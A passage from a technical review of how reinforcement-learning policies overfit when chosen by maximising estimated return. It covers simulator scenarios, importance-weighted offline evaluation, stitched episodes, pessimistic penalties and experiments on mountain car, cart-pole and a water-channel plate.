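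Those results assume that the learner can restart the simulator from any state it has already seen. For a learner limited to live episodes, Jia and colleagues construct a policy class for which the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity and the episode length. The learner would have to revisit states to find out which actions work there, but it almost never reaches the same state twice. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where the VC dimension more or less determines which classes a program can learn. Nobody has found an equivalent for live reinforcement learning.

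### A simple class that defeats every sample

Theorem 1 requires a finite action set. Ng and Jordan's Theorem 2 shows what can go wrong when the set is infinite, even for a very simple class in which each policy takes one fixed action in every state.

In their example, the start state leads to a state with reward +1 or one with reward −1, each with probability one half whatever the action, so every policy has a true return of 0. The trouble comes from how the simulator uses its random number p, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Ng and Jordan list all the sets that consist of finitely many intervals in that range, with rational endpoints and a total length of one half, and give each action its own set. The action leads to −1 if p falls inside its set and to +1 otherwise. Since every set has length one half, the simulator models the environment correctly.

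Suppose the learner draws three scenarios, with p equal to 0.12, 0.47 and 0.81. The set containing the intervals from 0.2 to 0.45 and from 0.5 to 0.75 has length one half and includes none of the three numbers. The action with that set earns +1 in every scenario, so its empirical return is 1. Some action will have an empirical return of 1 however many scenarios the learner draws, because there is always a set of length one half that misses any finite number of points.

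In this example the gap is 1 and the loss is 0, because all the actions are equally good. Adding an action that earns 0.9 every time would raise the loss to 0.9, because return maximisation would still pick an action that scored 1 but is worth 0.

A simpler simulator of the same environment sends every action to −1 when p ≤ 0.5 and to +1 otherwise. All the policies then get the same score on any set of scenarios, and that score approaches 0 as the number of scenarios grows. In the complicated simulator, different random numbers are lucky for different actions. The policy class and the environment are the same in both cases, so the number of scenarios the learner needs depends on the policy class and the simulator together. Each policy, run through the simulator, gives a rule that turns a state and a random number into the next state, and the set of these rules determines how many scenarios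 are needed.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to infinite action sets by restricting that set of rules. The rules must have a bounded pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical outputs. They must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the input changes the next state by at most B times as much, and a similar condition applies to the reward. The number of scenarios needed is then still polynomial, and it depends on B only through its logarithm. Smoothness matters because the policy acts repeatedly, so a small difference may grow by a factor of B at every step.

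Bartlett and Tewari show that a bounded pseudo-dimension isn't enough without some condition of this kind, using a contrived class whose pseudo-dimension is 1. Their less contrived example has a bounded fat-shattering dimension, a related measure that ignores small differences between outputs. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward equals the state. Each policy has a finite list of favoured start points, from which it sends the state to 0 and keeps it there. From any other positive start, it sends the state to just below 0 and then to −1 for good. Two policies can therefore lead to almost the same state after one step but to 0 and −1 after two. If the true starts are drawn from a very long list, the best policy favours every start on it, but a learner with a small sample can't identify the starts it hasn't seen. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss can come close to 8.1, the total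 discounted reward at stake from the second step on.

### A gridworld and a bicycle

Ng and Jordan tested PEGASUS on two tasks. One was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent starts in the lower-left corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the upper-right corner. On 20 percent of steps, the agent moves in a random direction. It sees only which of the eight neighbouring squares contain walls, so there are eight possible observations. A policy assigns one of four directions to each observation, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. Ng and Jordan scored every policy on the scenarios, kept the best, and averaged the results over 10,000 repetitions.

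Even "surprisingly small numbers of scenarios" produced good policies, and their average true return approached the best in the class as the number of scenarios grew. Returns in this task lie between about −64 and −8, so the union bound for 30 scenarios would allow a score to be about 27 points too high.

Ng and Jordan also ran the search with a deliberately scrambled simulator. For each pair of state and action, it multiplied the random number by a fixed integer between 1 and 1,000 and kept only the fractional part. The result is still evenly spread between 0 and 1, so every policy's true return stays the same. In the plain simulator, a given random number causes the same accidental move wherever the agent is. Scrambling removes that common element, which makes the policies' luck less alike. As Ng and Jordan had predicted, the search then found slightly worse policies.

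In the other task, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal 1 kilometre away, and it fell over if it tilted more than 12 degrees. The policy set the handlebar torque and the rider's lean, each from a weighted sum of 15 hand-picked features. Ng and Jordan trained the 30 weights on 30 scenarios of 500 steps each, with extra reward for progress towards the goal. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides. All ten policies had median distances between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres, and the worst of the 500 rides was also about 1.07 kilometres. A ride can be slightly shorter than a kilometre because the goal has a radius of 10 metres. The earlier work that introduced the simulator had reported rides of about 7 kilometres and a single best trial of 1.7 kilometres.

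This is far from the theory. Bartlett and Tewari's explicit formula requires more than a trillion scenarios for 30 weights, 500 steps, 100 arithmetic operations per calculation and an error of a tenth of the range.

### Why did practice beat the bounds?

The union bound is not very loose when the policies' estimation errors are independent. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decided whether each of the 65,536 policies won or lost each episode. The luckiest policy would win about 26 of its 30 episodes and score 0.87 against a true return of 0.5. Its error would be 0.37, compared with the bound's limit of 0.48.

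On real tasks, scores are usually inflated less than this bound allows. Hoeffding's inequality allows for returns that jump between the two ends of the range, and most returns vary less. If the standard deviation were a tenth of the range and the errors were roughly normal, the highest of 65,536 independent scores would be only about 0.08 too high. Testing every policy on the same scenarios reduces the inflation further, but the union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if the same data never inflated two policies' scores at once. The union bound also requires an accurate score for every policy, including those too poor for luck to plausibly put them in first place. In the gridworld, for example, many of the 65,536 policies must spend most of the episode walking into walls.

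The bicycle result may be due as much to the designers' choices as to the statistics. They picked the features by hand and used what was essentially gradient ascent, which examines only a small part of the policy class. They also reported no training returns to compare with the test rides, so the experiment shows that the chosen policies were good but not how large the gap between training and test returns was.

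However, Strens and Moore (2002), in *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons*, tested PEGASUS on two other control problems, getting a car up a hill and a difficult pursuit task, and report an "overfitting" effect. In an earlier paper on the same two tasks, *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests*, they had found that changing the scenarios during learning could help policies generalise.

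Bounds based on the number of weights also overstate how fast the gap grows as networks get larger. Wang and colleagues derived one that is proportional to the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of episodes, and trained neural-network policies on 128 episodes of an artificial task. Going from 65,600 to 1.1 million weights raises the bound about fourfold, but the measured gap only doubled, from 0.204 to 0.418. The gap was smallest, at 0.183, for a network with 131,300 weights.

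### Recorded episodes and tighter bounds

Everything above assumes a simulator that can run any policy. Peshkin and Mukherjee (2001), in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, consider a learner that has only episodes recorded under one policy and must use them to evaluate all the others. They multiply each recorded return by a weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the recording policy. The estimate is then right on average, but the weights can be very large. With two actions, T steps and a recording policy that chooses at random, a weight can reach 2ᵀ(1 − c)ᵀ, where c is the smallest probability that any policy gives to any action. For c = 0.1 and 20 steps, that is about 127,000.

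Their main bound on the number of episodes is proportional to

(V_max/ε) · 2ᵀ(1 − c)ᵀ · (log(1/δ) + 𝒦),

where V_max is the largest possible return. The term 𝒦 measures the size of the class by the logarithm of its covering number, the number of small balls that it takes to cover all the policies, so that near-identical policies count as one. Peshkin and Mukherjee compare this with an earlier bound by Kearns and colleagues, which contains (V_max/ε)² and 2²ᵀ. They note that both bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps, and give as the advantage of theirs that it is linear in V_max/ε instead of quadratic.

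The number of episodes can't in general grow linearly with the inverse of the error, because halving the error takes four times as many episodes even for one policy that the learner tests directly. The mistake seems to be in the variance used in Bernstein's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but accounts for variance. With the usual form of Bernstein's inequality, the number of episodes again grows with the inverse square of the error, and the remaining improvement is the smaller exponential factor, 2ᵀ instead of 2²ᵀ.

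They also show that a well-chosen recording policy can replace the exponential factor with a power of T if the class has a fixed number of parameters and is smooth enough. They propose using the bounds to choose between policy classes as well as to set sample sizes. But they concede that worst-case assumptions often make such bounds "far too loose for practical use", and suggest measuring the richness of a class on the actual data instead.

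A later family of bounds, called PAC-Bayes, replaces the log K penalty for the size of the whole class. The learner fixes a "prior" distribution over policies before seeing any data, and afterwards chooses a distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The penalty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen distribution has moved from the prior. With an even prior over 65,536 policies, choosing a single policy gives a penalty of log 65,536 ≈ 11, the same as in the union bound. Spreading the choice evenly over 4,096 policies that all do well reduces the penalty to log 16 ≈ 2.8. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier survey of such bounds for bandit problems, in which an episode has only one step. That survey's findings suggest that the approach is most valuable when the class is large but its good policies lie close together.

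In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) extend these bounds to data in which each step depends on the one before. They report guarantees tight enough to be informative for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that trains neural-network policies, on several continuous control tasks. Their variant of the algorithm, which optimises the bound during training, performed competitively.

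## What changes when another policy collected the episodes?

Without a simulator, the cart-pole engineer can't run every candidate. Joseph and colleagues point out that collecting separate episodes for each policy in an infinite class would take an infinite amount of data. Trying out candidates may also be unacceptable where a bad policy can be costly or dangerous, and Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give advertising, medical treatment and personalised teaching as examples. The engineer therefore has to score every policy in the class on the same batch of off-policy data. The scores depend on how closely each policy matches the recorded actions as well as on the luck in the recorded returns.

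### Reweighting the recorded episodes

Peshkin and Mukherjee's way of weighting recorded returns is called importance sampling. With μ for the recording policy and π for the new one, the weight of episode i is a product over its steps,

Wᵢ = ∏ π(a | x) / μ(a | x),

where x is what the policy observed at a step and a is the recorded action. The estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) · [W₁R₁ + … + WₙRₙ].

In a one-step task, the recording policy μ takes action a with probability μ(a), so a makes up that fraction of the record on average. Weighting each occurrence by π(a)/μ(a) converts the fraction to π(a). The weighted estimate is therefore right on average for a policy π fixed in advance, provided that μ sometimes takes every action π might take and that nothing outside the record influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, a doctor chose treatments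 based on unrecorded symptoms that also affected recovery.

Choosing the policy with the highest weighted score brings back selection bias in a new form. Suppose the batch holds four one-step episodes, each with a different context (the situation the policy observes before it acts). The recording policy chose between two actions with equal probability. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, whatever the action, so every policy has a true return of 0.5. The logged rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

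| Policy | Weights | Average weight | Importance-sampling score | Self-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, like the recording policy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeats all four logged actions | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Repeats the first two, switches the last two | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Switches all four | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The policy that repeats the logged actions takes each of them with probability 1, while the recording policy took each with probability 1/2. Every weight is therefore 2, and the score is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.0, twice the average logged reward of 0.5.

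More episodes don't help if each one comes from a new context and the policy class is flexible enough to treat every context separately. The top score is then twice the fraction of logged rewards that equal 1, which averages 1.0 however many episodes there are. With 25 equally likely actions, the weights reach 25 and the top score averages 12.5, even though no episode can earn more than 1.

### Repeating the data and avoiding it

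*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) named this failure "propensity overfitting". The propensity is the probability with which the recording policy took the logged action. If all the rewards are positive, a policy can raise its estimated score by repeating the logged actions, good or bad. If all the rewards are negative, it can raise its score to zero by choosing actions that aren't in the log. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the true ranking of one-step policies, but it can change which policy gets the highest estimated score.

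The average weight provides a check, because its expected value is 1 for any policy fixed in advance. An average of 2, as in the second row of the table, is a warning. Swaminathan and Joachims correct the score by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

V̂_SN(π) = [W₁R₁ + … + WₙRₙ] / [W₁ + … + Wₙ].

This self-normalised score always lies within the range of the observed rewards, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's score. It has some bias in small samples, which disappears as n grows.

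One test of the correction turned labelled datasets into logs by letting a weak policy guess the labels and recording only how many it got wrong. In one dataset, TMC, each item has 22 yes-or-no labels. When every reward was shifted to be negative, the method without normalisation learned a policy with an average weight of 0.000 that got 17.3 labels wrong per item, which is worse than random guessing. When every reward was shifted to be positive, its policy had an average weight of 2.8 and got 2.2 wrong. The self-normalised version got about 2.1 wrong in both cases, with average weights of 0.94. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation*, a 2026 paper on a rival correction, still describes self-normalisation as a standard tool for practitioners.

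But both the check and the correction fail for the policy in the third row of the table, which repeats the two actions that happened to earn a reward and switches away from the two that didn't. Its average weight is exactly 1 and its self-normalised score is 1.0, but its individual weights are 2, 2, 0 and 0, when the expected weight within each context is 1. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows that a learner can in effect give itself fewer very sick patients on paper, which no policy can do in practice, by disagreeing with the recorded actions wherever outcomes were poor.

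In the four-context example, the choice does no harm because all policies are equally good. Liu and colleagues give an example where it does. In half the contexts, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. In the other contexts, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy averages 0. With few episodes and only one positive reward in the log, the learner can score 1 on the logged data by avoiding every other logged action. Avoiding an action that earned −1 can't improve the reward, because −1 is the best available in that context, and may lower it, because more than half of the untried actions earn −5.

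Held-out data don't reliably expose the problem if the engineer uses the same kind of weights to score the policy on them. In an invented hospital, half the patients recover under any treatment (a return of 1) and half die under any treatment (a return of 0). The learner's policy copies the clinicians for the first group but gives the second a treatment that clinicians chose 1 percent of the time. If the held-out set contains 100 patients from each group, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody in the second group received that treatment. In that case, the whole second group has zero weight and the policy's self-normalised score is 1.0. The average score across all held-out sets with this mix of patients is 0.63, although the policy is worth 0.5 and nobody used the held-out data to choose it.

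Liu and colleagues reject two other remedies. Making all the rewards non-negative removes the incentive to avoid bad contexts under plain importance sampling, but it doesn't help the self-normalised version, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy scores highest. Allowing only actions that the recording policy takes with some minimum probability still admits actions that don't appear in the data for similar states.

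Their own correction allows an action in state x only if the record contains that action in some state within a distance δ of x. This keeps the total weight in each neighbourhood above a minimum, provided the policy doesn't change too sharply between nearby states. If the four contexts are more than δ apart, only the logged action is allowed in each, which leaves one policy with a self-normalised score of 0.5. The learner can then only imitate the logged actions, but further data allow it to choose others.

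Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth, using 1,000 recorded episodes for training and 1,000 for validation. On a scale where random dosing scores 0 and the best policy found with live access to the simulator scores 100, their policies averaged a true return of 96, and the validation score underestimated this by about 1 point. Self-normalised weighting with a penalty for variance averaged 77 and overestimated the return by 16 points, although its results varied a lot across the five runs. In a version of the simulator where the observations captured the full state, a value-learning method scored 100, compared with 90 for their method.

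On hospital records of sepsis patients, the method's estimated score was 92, compared with 81 for the clinicians. This is weaker evidence because nobody treated patients with the policy, and the score was estimated using importance weights, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,995 test patients to 437.

### Stitching artificial episodes together

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Model-free Monte Carlo–like policy evaluation*, avoid weights altogether. They cut the recordings into single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and join these into episodes that the new policy might have produced:

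1. Begin at the start state.
2. Work out the action that the policy would take in the current state.
3. Among the unused transitions, find the one nearest to that state and action, adding the distance between the states to the distance between the actions.
4. Collect its reward, move to its recorded next state, and remove the transition from the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the episode has T transitions.
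6. Build p episodes in this way and average their returns.

The method needs at least pT transitions, and it doesn't need to know the recording policy's probabilities. Its weakness is that almost every join involves a small jump. Suppose the next state, the reward and the policy's action change by at most L_f, L_ρ and L_π times as much as their inputs. The bias is then at most C · α, with

C = L_ρ · Σₜ Σᵢ [L_f(1 + L_π)]ⁱ,

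where t runs from 0 to T − 1 and i from 0 to T − t − 1. The distance α is the smallest radius at which a ball around any state and action contains at least pT recorded pairs.

The constant C can be very large because an early jump affects every later step. For 15 steps, C is 120 · L_ρ if L_f(1 + L_π) equals 1 and about 65,500 · L_ρ if it equals 2. In Fonteneau and colleagues' 15-step test problem, with 10,000 transitions and ten artificial episodes, the bound is roughly 10,000, although no policy's expected return can exceed 2.4. The estimates themselves were still close to the true expected returns.

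More artificial episodes reduce the noise but use up the nearest transitions, so later ones have to jump further. With 10,000 transitions, the estimates improved as p rose and then got worse. Joseph and colleagues, who later used the method to choose controllers, put the two effects into one bound. For a policy fixed in advance, with returns between A and B, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

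V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − d(π) − (B − A) · √(log(1/δ) / 2p).

The last term is the error from having only p episodes. The distance term d(π) adds up the jumps in the worst artificial episode, each multiplied by its possible effect on the remaining rewards. It is larger for policies whose actions differ more from the recorded ones. A flexible policy can still overfit by steering the stitched episodes through lucky transitions, but any long jumps this requires increase d(π).

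### Too few episodes, or no record at all

The error in any off-policy score splits in much the same way:

V̂(π) − V(π) = [V̂(π) − E V̂(π)] + [E V̂(π) − V(π)].

The first bracket is the error due to chance in the sample, which causes selection bias. It shrinks with more episodes unless the policy class can fit each new context separately. The second bracket includes any error from actions that the data never cover, and more episodes from the same recording policy won't remove that error.

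Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in 20 percent of contexts the new policy takes an action that the recording policy never takes. In the other 80 percent it earns 0.5 on average. Its true return is then between 0.4 and 0.6, and more recordings from the same recording policy wouldn't narrow that range.

Each estimator makes an assumption about the missing reward. Plain importance sampling counts it as 0 and gives 0.4 on average. The self-normalised version in effect assumes that the missing cases resemble the others, and gives about 0.5 in a large sample. Model-Free Monte Carlo uses the rewards of the nearest recorded actions. With a large sample, the engineer could at least detect the missing data from the average weight of 0.8, but with a small one, the engineer can't tell an action that μ never takes from one that it takes 1 percent of the time.

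### Learning values from a fixed batch

Many offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In one-step tasks, this has an advantage over maximising a weighted return. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) calls an objective "action-stable" if a single prediction is the best fit whichever action the recording policy took. Fitting Q to the rewards has this property, but maximising a weighted return generally doesn't. With positive rewards, a very flexible policy copies the logged actions, so it would be different if the recording policy had randomly chosen other actions.

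They also define "bandit error" as the loss due to seeing only one action's reward in each context, and separate it from the losses due to a limited policy class and a finite sample. Bandit error can be negative. If the recording policy is nearly optimal and rewards are very noisy, copying its actions may work better than learning from the rewards.

Their guarantee for value learning is

loss ≤ (2/√τ) · √(mean squared error of Q̂),

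where the error is measured on the recording policy's actions and τ is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action. The multiplier is 2.8 for a fair coin and 20 for τ = 0.01, and at τ = 0 there is no guarantee.

In the four-context example, a value learner might fit the logged rewards exactly and estimate 0.5 for each untried action. It would repeat the first two logged actions, switch the last two and predict a return of 0.75, which is still too high, but less so than 1.0.

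Tasks with many steps make the overestimation worse. The learner repeatedly moves Q̂(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over its actions a′. This update is called a Bellman backup. Take a state with 21 actions, all worth 0, whose returns have a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain one action 100 times and the other 20 once each, the highest estimate averages about 1.9 and almost always belongs to one of the rarely tried actions. For an action that the data don't contain at all, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum can select it merely because its randomly chosen initial value was high.

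An offline learner can't try an action to check whether its value is overestimated, as a learner with live access would. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe how the error spreads as each backup uses the estimate for the next state. With γ = 0.99, an upward error of 0.1 in the maximum at every backup builds up to about 10.

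Combining value estimates with importance weights doesn't fully solve this. Doubly robust estimators start from Q̂ and use importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded rewards. Thomas and Brunskill blended such an estimator with a model of the task and often cut the mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but they aimed to evaluate a given policy. Liu and colleagues warn that when the same data are also used to choose the policy, the policy can overfit the remaining errors in Q̂. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that if the network fits every reward exactly, no errors remain to correct and the method reduces to plain value learning.

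### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The pessimistic reply is to lower the estimated value of each action according to how poorly the data cover it:

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a).

The policy then takes the action with the highest Q̃. Suppose Γ really does limit the error of Q̂ for every action. Write a* for the best action in a state and â for the chosen one. For a single decision,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

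With the penalty, the loss is at most 2Γ(a*), twice the penalty on the best action, however poorly the data cover the others. Without it, the limit is Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and the chosen action â may well be one that the data barely cover. Over many steps, the guarantee likewise depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. In the following invented example, rewards are 0 or 1 and the penalty is β divided by the square root of the number of tries.

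| Action | Tries | Estimate | True value | Q̃ at β = 0.5 | Q̃ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With no penalty, the learner picks C and loses 0.6 compared with B. At β = 0.5 it picks B. At β = 1 it picks the familiar action A and loses 0.3. The batch alone doesn't show which β is right, because five tries are too few to establish that B is worth 0.8.

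An early form of pessimism based the penalty on distance. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues looked for the action sequence with the best guaranteed return in any environment consistent with the data, for tasks without randomness. They stitched transitions together as before, but reduced each reward by the size of the jump needed to reach it times the largest effect, per unit of distance, that the jump could have on later rewards. This gives a lower bound on the return if the engineer supplies valid limits on how sharply the environment can change. If those limits are higher than necessary, the bound is too low and the policy too conservative.

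*Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to the choice between finished policies. The method trains each candidate on the first part of the data, scores it on the next part, adds that part to the training data and repeats. It then picks the candidate whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound. It always picks one, unlike methods that deploy a policy only if improvement is guaranteed. On a navigation task with 70 candidates, it identified the best one, while three other estimates did not. This result comes from a single task, and the interval covers only sampling error. The method also assumes that the policy that collected the data visits every relevant state and action, so it can't identify risks from actions missing from the data.

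### Small datasets in 2025 and 2026

Offline benchmarks typically supply a million or more recorded steps. In *Sparse-Reg*, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup (2025) used between 5,000 and 100,000, mostly from expert controllers of simulated robots. They tested three well-known algorithms that already discourage actions unlike the recorded ones. With 10,000 steps, equivalent to about ten full-length episodes, IQL averaged a return of 224 on a two-legged walker. After they removed 95 percent of the network's weights, keeping those with the most influence on the training error, it averaged 4,928. Another of the algorithms, TD3+BC, improved less on a running robot, from 199 to 1,038, with a standard deviation of 1,263 between training runs.

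Lack of coverage can't fully explain the poor original returns, since the same recordings were enough to train a much better policy. Arnob and colleagues looked for ordinary overfitting by training a network to imitate 50,000 recorded steps and testing it on 200,000 others from the same recording policy. Its error on the training steps kept falling while its error on the others rose. Keeping a policy close to the recorded actions requires predicting what the recording policy would do in new states, and a large network can also overfit when learning to make those predictions.

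Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *Less is More* that pessimistic methods can become too cautious on datasets that are small or have poor coverage, sometimes with large drops in performance. They attribute part of the problem to the squared error that value learners minimise. When data are scarce, reducing that error tends to strengthen the link between the network's responses at one step and at the next, which can destabilise training. To counter this, they group transitions that affect the network in similar ways, draw each training batch from a single group, and add a penalty to weaken the link that remains. This raised returns by about 30 percent over earlier methods on some benchmarks, with the clearest gains on small datasets.

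## What happened when return maximisation was tried on simple control tasks?

A robotics group at MIT tried return maximisation on recorded data in two papers. The method usually beat the standard way of fitting a model when the learner had only two or three parameters to set. But when the learner had to set the weights of up to 16 overlapping functions from a handful of episodes, it picked policies that did worse than doing nothing.

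### Choosing a model by its policy's return

An engineer with recordings of a system often fits a model of its physics, then plans a policy in that model. The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. This works well if some setting of the parameters describes the real system. Otherwise, the setting that predicts best overall may still give a poor policy, because the parameters are also fitted to states that a good policy would never visit. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later named this problem.

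Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, proposed a method called Reward Based Model Search (RBMS), which treats a model as an indirect way of writing down a policy. In cart-pole, each combination of cart mass, pole mass and pole length stands for the policy that would be optimal if those numbers were correct. The numbers can be physically wrong as long as the policy works. The search has five steps:

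1. Start from the maximum-likelihood parameters or from a random setting.
2. Move one parameter up and down by a fixed step, and plan the best policy for each resulting model.
3. Score each policy on the recordings with Model-Free Monte Carlo, using ten stitched episodes.
4. Keep moving in the direction that raises the score until neither neighbour improves on it, then go on to the next parameter.
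5. Halve the step and repeat until it is very small, then run the whole search again from other starting points.

This is return maximisation over a policy class with two or three adjustable numbers.

Joseph and colleagues tested return maximisation on three tasks in which the learner's model was wrong by design. In mountain car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. It loses 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, so a return of −500 means the car never reached the top. The real environment had a rock on the slope, which cut the car's speed by an amount c, and an extra valley to the left where the slope pulled four times as hard. The learner's two-parameter model had no rock and used the same physics in both valleys.

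In the cart-pole task, wind pushed the leaning pole downwards with a force that depended on a setting f, and the pole's angle was subject to random noise. The learner's model had three parameters and did not include the wind. Each step earned up to 1 point, depending on how upright the pole was, for a maximum total of 500. The training data for both tasks came from random actions.

The third task used real hardware. A flat plate, 20 centimetres tall, stood in a channel of flowing water, hinged at its trailing edge to a motor-driven cart. The controller had to keep the plate pointing into the current, which tends to swing it round like a weather vane. The learner used the standard cart-pole model, which does not include the water. The data consisted of 316 episodes, about 45 minutes in total, recorded using deliberately poor hand-designed controllers.

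The table compares RBMS with maximum likelihood, which was applied both to the same small model and to a large tabular model that stores separate dynamics for every cell of a grid. The values for RBMS include one standard error. The wind setting in cart-pole was f = 0.2 and the rock setting in mountain car was c = 0.005.

| Task | Episodes | Small model, chosen by return (RBMS) | Small model, fitted by likelihood | Large table, fitted by likelihood |
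|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (return) | 50 | −285 ± 88 | −500 | −500 |
| | 100 | −217 ± 73 | −500 | −500 |
| | 500 | −135 ± 15 | −500 | −468 |
| | 5,000 | −111 ± 1 | −500 | −112 |
| Cart-pole (return) | 50 | 289 ± 27 | 171 | 52 |
| | 100 | 372 ± 9 | 179 | 68 |
| | 500 | 364 ± 2 | 181 | 119 |
| | 5,000 | 370 ± 7 | 173 | 184 |
| | 20,000 | 387 ± 5 | 171 | 248 |
| Pole in water (seconds upright) | 50 | 2.3 ± 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
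| | 150 | 6.3 ± 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| | 316 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

(These numbers come from data embedded in the paper's PDF, where the method has the label "POPS". The plots label it RBMS, and the values match what the text reports for RBMS, including ten successful 10-second trials in the water.)

### Small classes need less data

With 50 episodes, RBMS performed well below its eventual level on every task, and its results varied a lot. On average it still did better than the large table, although the difference on the water task was within the noise. So maximising return doesn't always produce a worse policy than fitting a model, even with very little data.

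The size of the class matters too. The mountain-car grid has 500 × 250 cells and two actions, so the large table must learn about 250,000 combinations separately. The water task had about 196,000 combinations, but even 45 minutes of continuous recording at 50 steps a second would have produced only 135,000 steps. The table did catch up when data were plentiful, after 5,000 episodes in mountain car and, according to Joseph and colleagues, about 50,000 in cart-pole.

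The large table has far more parameters than RBMS and fits them by likelihood rather than return. The experiment has no learner that maximises return over a large class, which is the combination most likely to overfit.

Another mountain-car learner provides the clearest evidence that choosing by return can hurt performance when there are few episodes. It fitted the small model by likelihood after the experimenters had removed the data from the left-hand valley. With 50 episodes it scored −174 (standard error 5), while RBMS scored −285 (standard error 88). With 100 episodes it scored −179 and RBMS scored −217. More data left its score near −180 because its model still didn't include the rock, while RBMS reached −135 at 500 episodes and −114 at 750.

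Both learners chose from the same two-parameter class, so class size can't explain the difference. The likelihood fit used every remaining transition to estimate the two parameters, while RBMS scored each candidate on ten stitched episodes, so a few lucky or badly joined transitions could change its ranking. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because someone had to know which data to discard. Joseph and colleagues point out that this is very hard to know in a system like the water channel.

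Another set of mountain-car results in the PDF, without the trimmed learner, indicates how unreliable the method was. At 50 episodes, RBMS averaged −430.33 with a standard error of 69.67. The average is exactly one standard error above −500. This can only happen if every run but one scored −500, so only one run found a policy that reached the top of the hill.

The comparison also depended on how wrong the model was. With 10,000 cart-pole episodes and a slight wind (f = 0.1), likelihood scored slightly higher than RBMS (453 against 446). At f = 0.3, likelihood scored 43 and RBMS 385, while planning with the true dynamics scored 413. The case for choosing by return therefore depends on the model being wrong enough that maximising likelihood leads to poor control.

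Joseph and colleagues also state that RBMS does no worse than maximum likelihood in expectation, even with limited data. Their argument requires the search to accept a step only if the estimated gain is more than twice the largest possible stitching bias, but the published algorithm accepts any estimated gain. The limit on the bias also applies to a policy fixed in advance, whereas the search keeps policies because they scored well. Finally, the limit assumes that small changes in the state have small effects, which is not true near the rock because it changes the car's speed abruptly.

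The results show how good the policies were, but not the generalisation gap, because none of them includes the score V̂ that RBMS gave to its chosen policy.

### Letting the data choose the class

In the follow-up, Joseph, Velez and Roy address the case of a large class by adapting structural risk minimisation, a remedy from supervised learning. Joseph's doctoral thesis, *Decision making in the presence of complex dynamics from limited, batch data* (2014), presents the two approaches together.

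The designer first arranges the policies in nested classes,

Π₁ ⊆ Π₂ ⊆ Π₃ ⊆ …,

so that each class contains all the policies of the one before and usually some more. This has to happen before anyone looks at the data. The learner finds the best-scoring policy in each class, subtracts a penalty that is larger for richer classes, and keeps the policy with the highest result. In this invented example, returns lie between 0 and 1:

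| Class | Top score, 100 episodes | Penalty | Result | Top score, 400 episodes | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Π₂ | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.075 | 0.535 |
| Π₃ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Plain return maximisation picks a policy from Π₃ with either 100 or 400 episodes. The penalised version picks from Π₂ with 100 episodes and from Π₃ with 400, because quadrupling the data halves the penalty.

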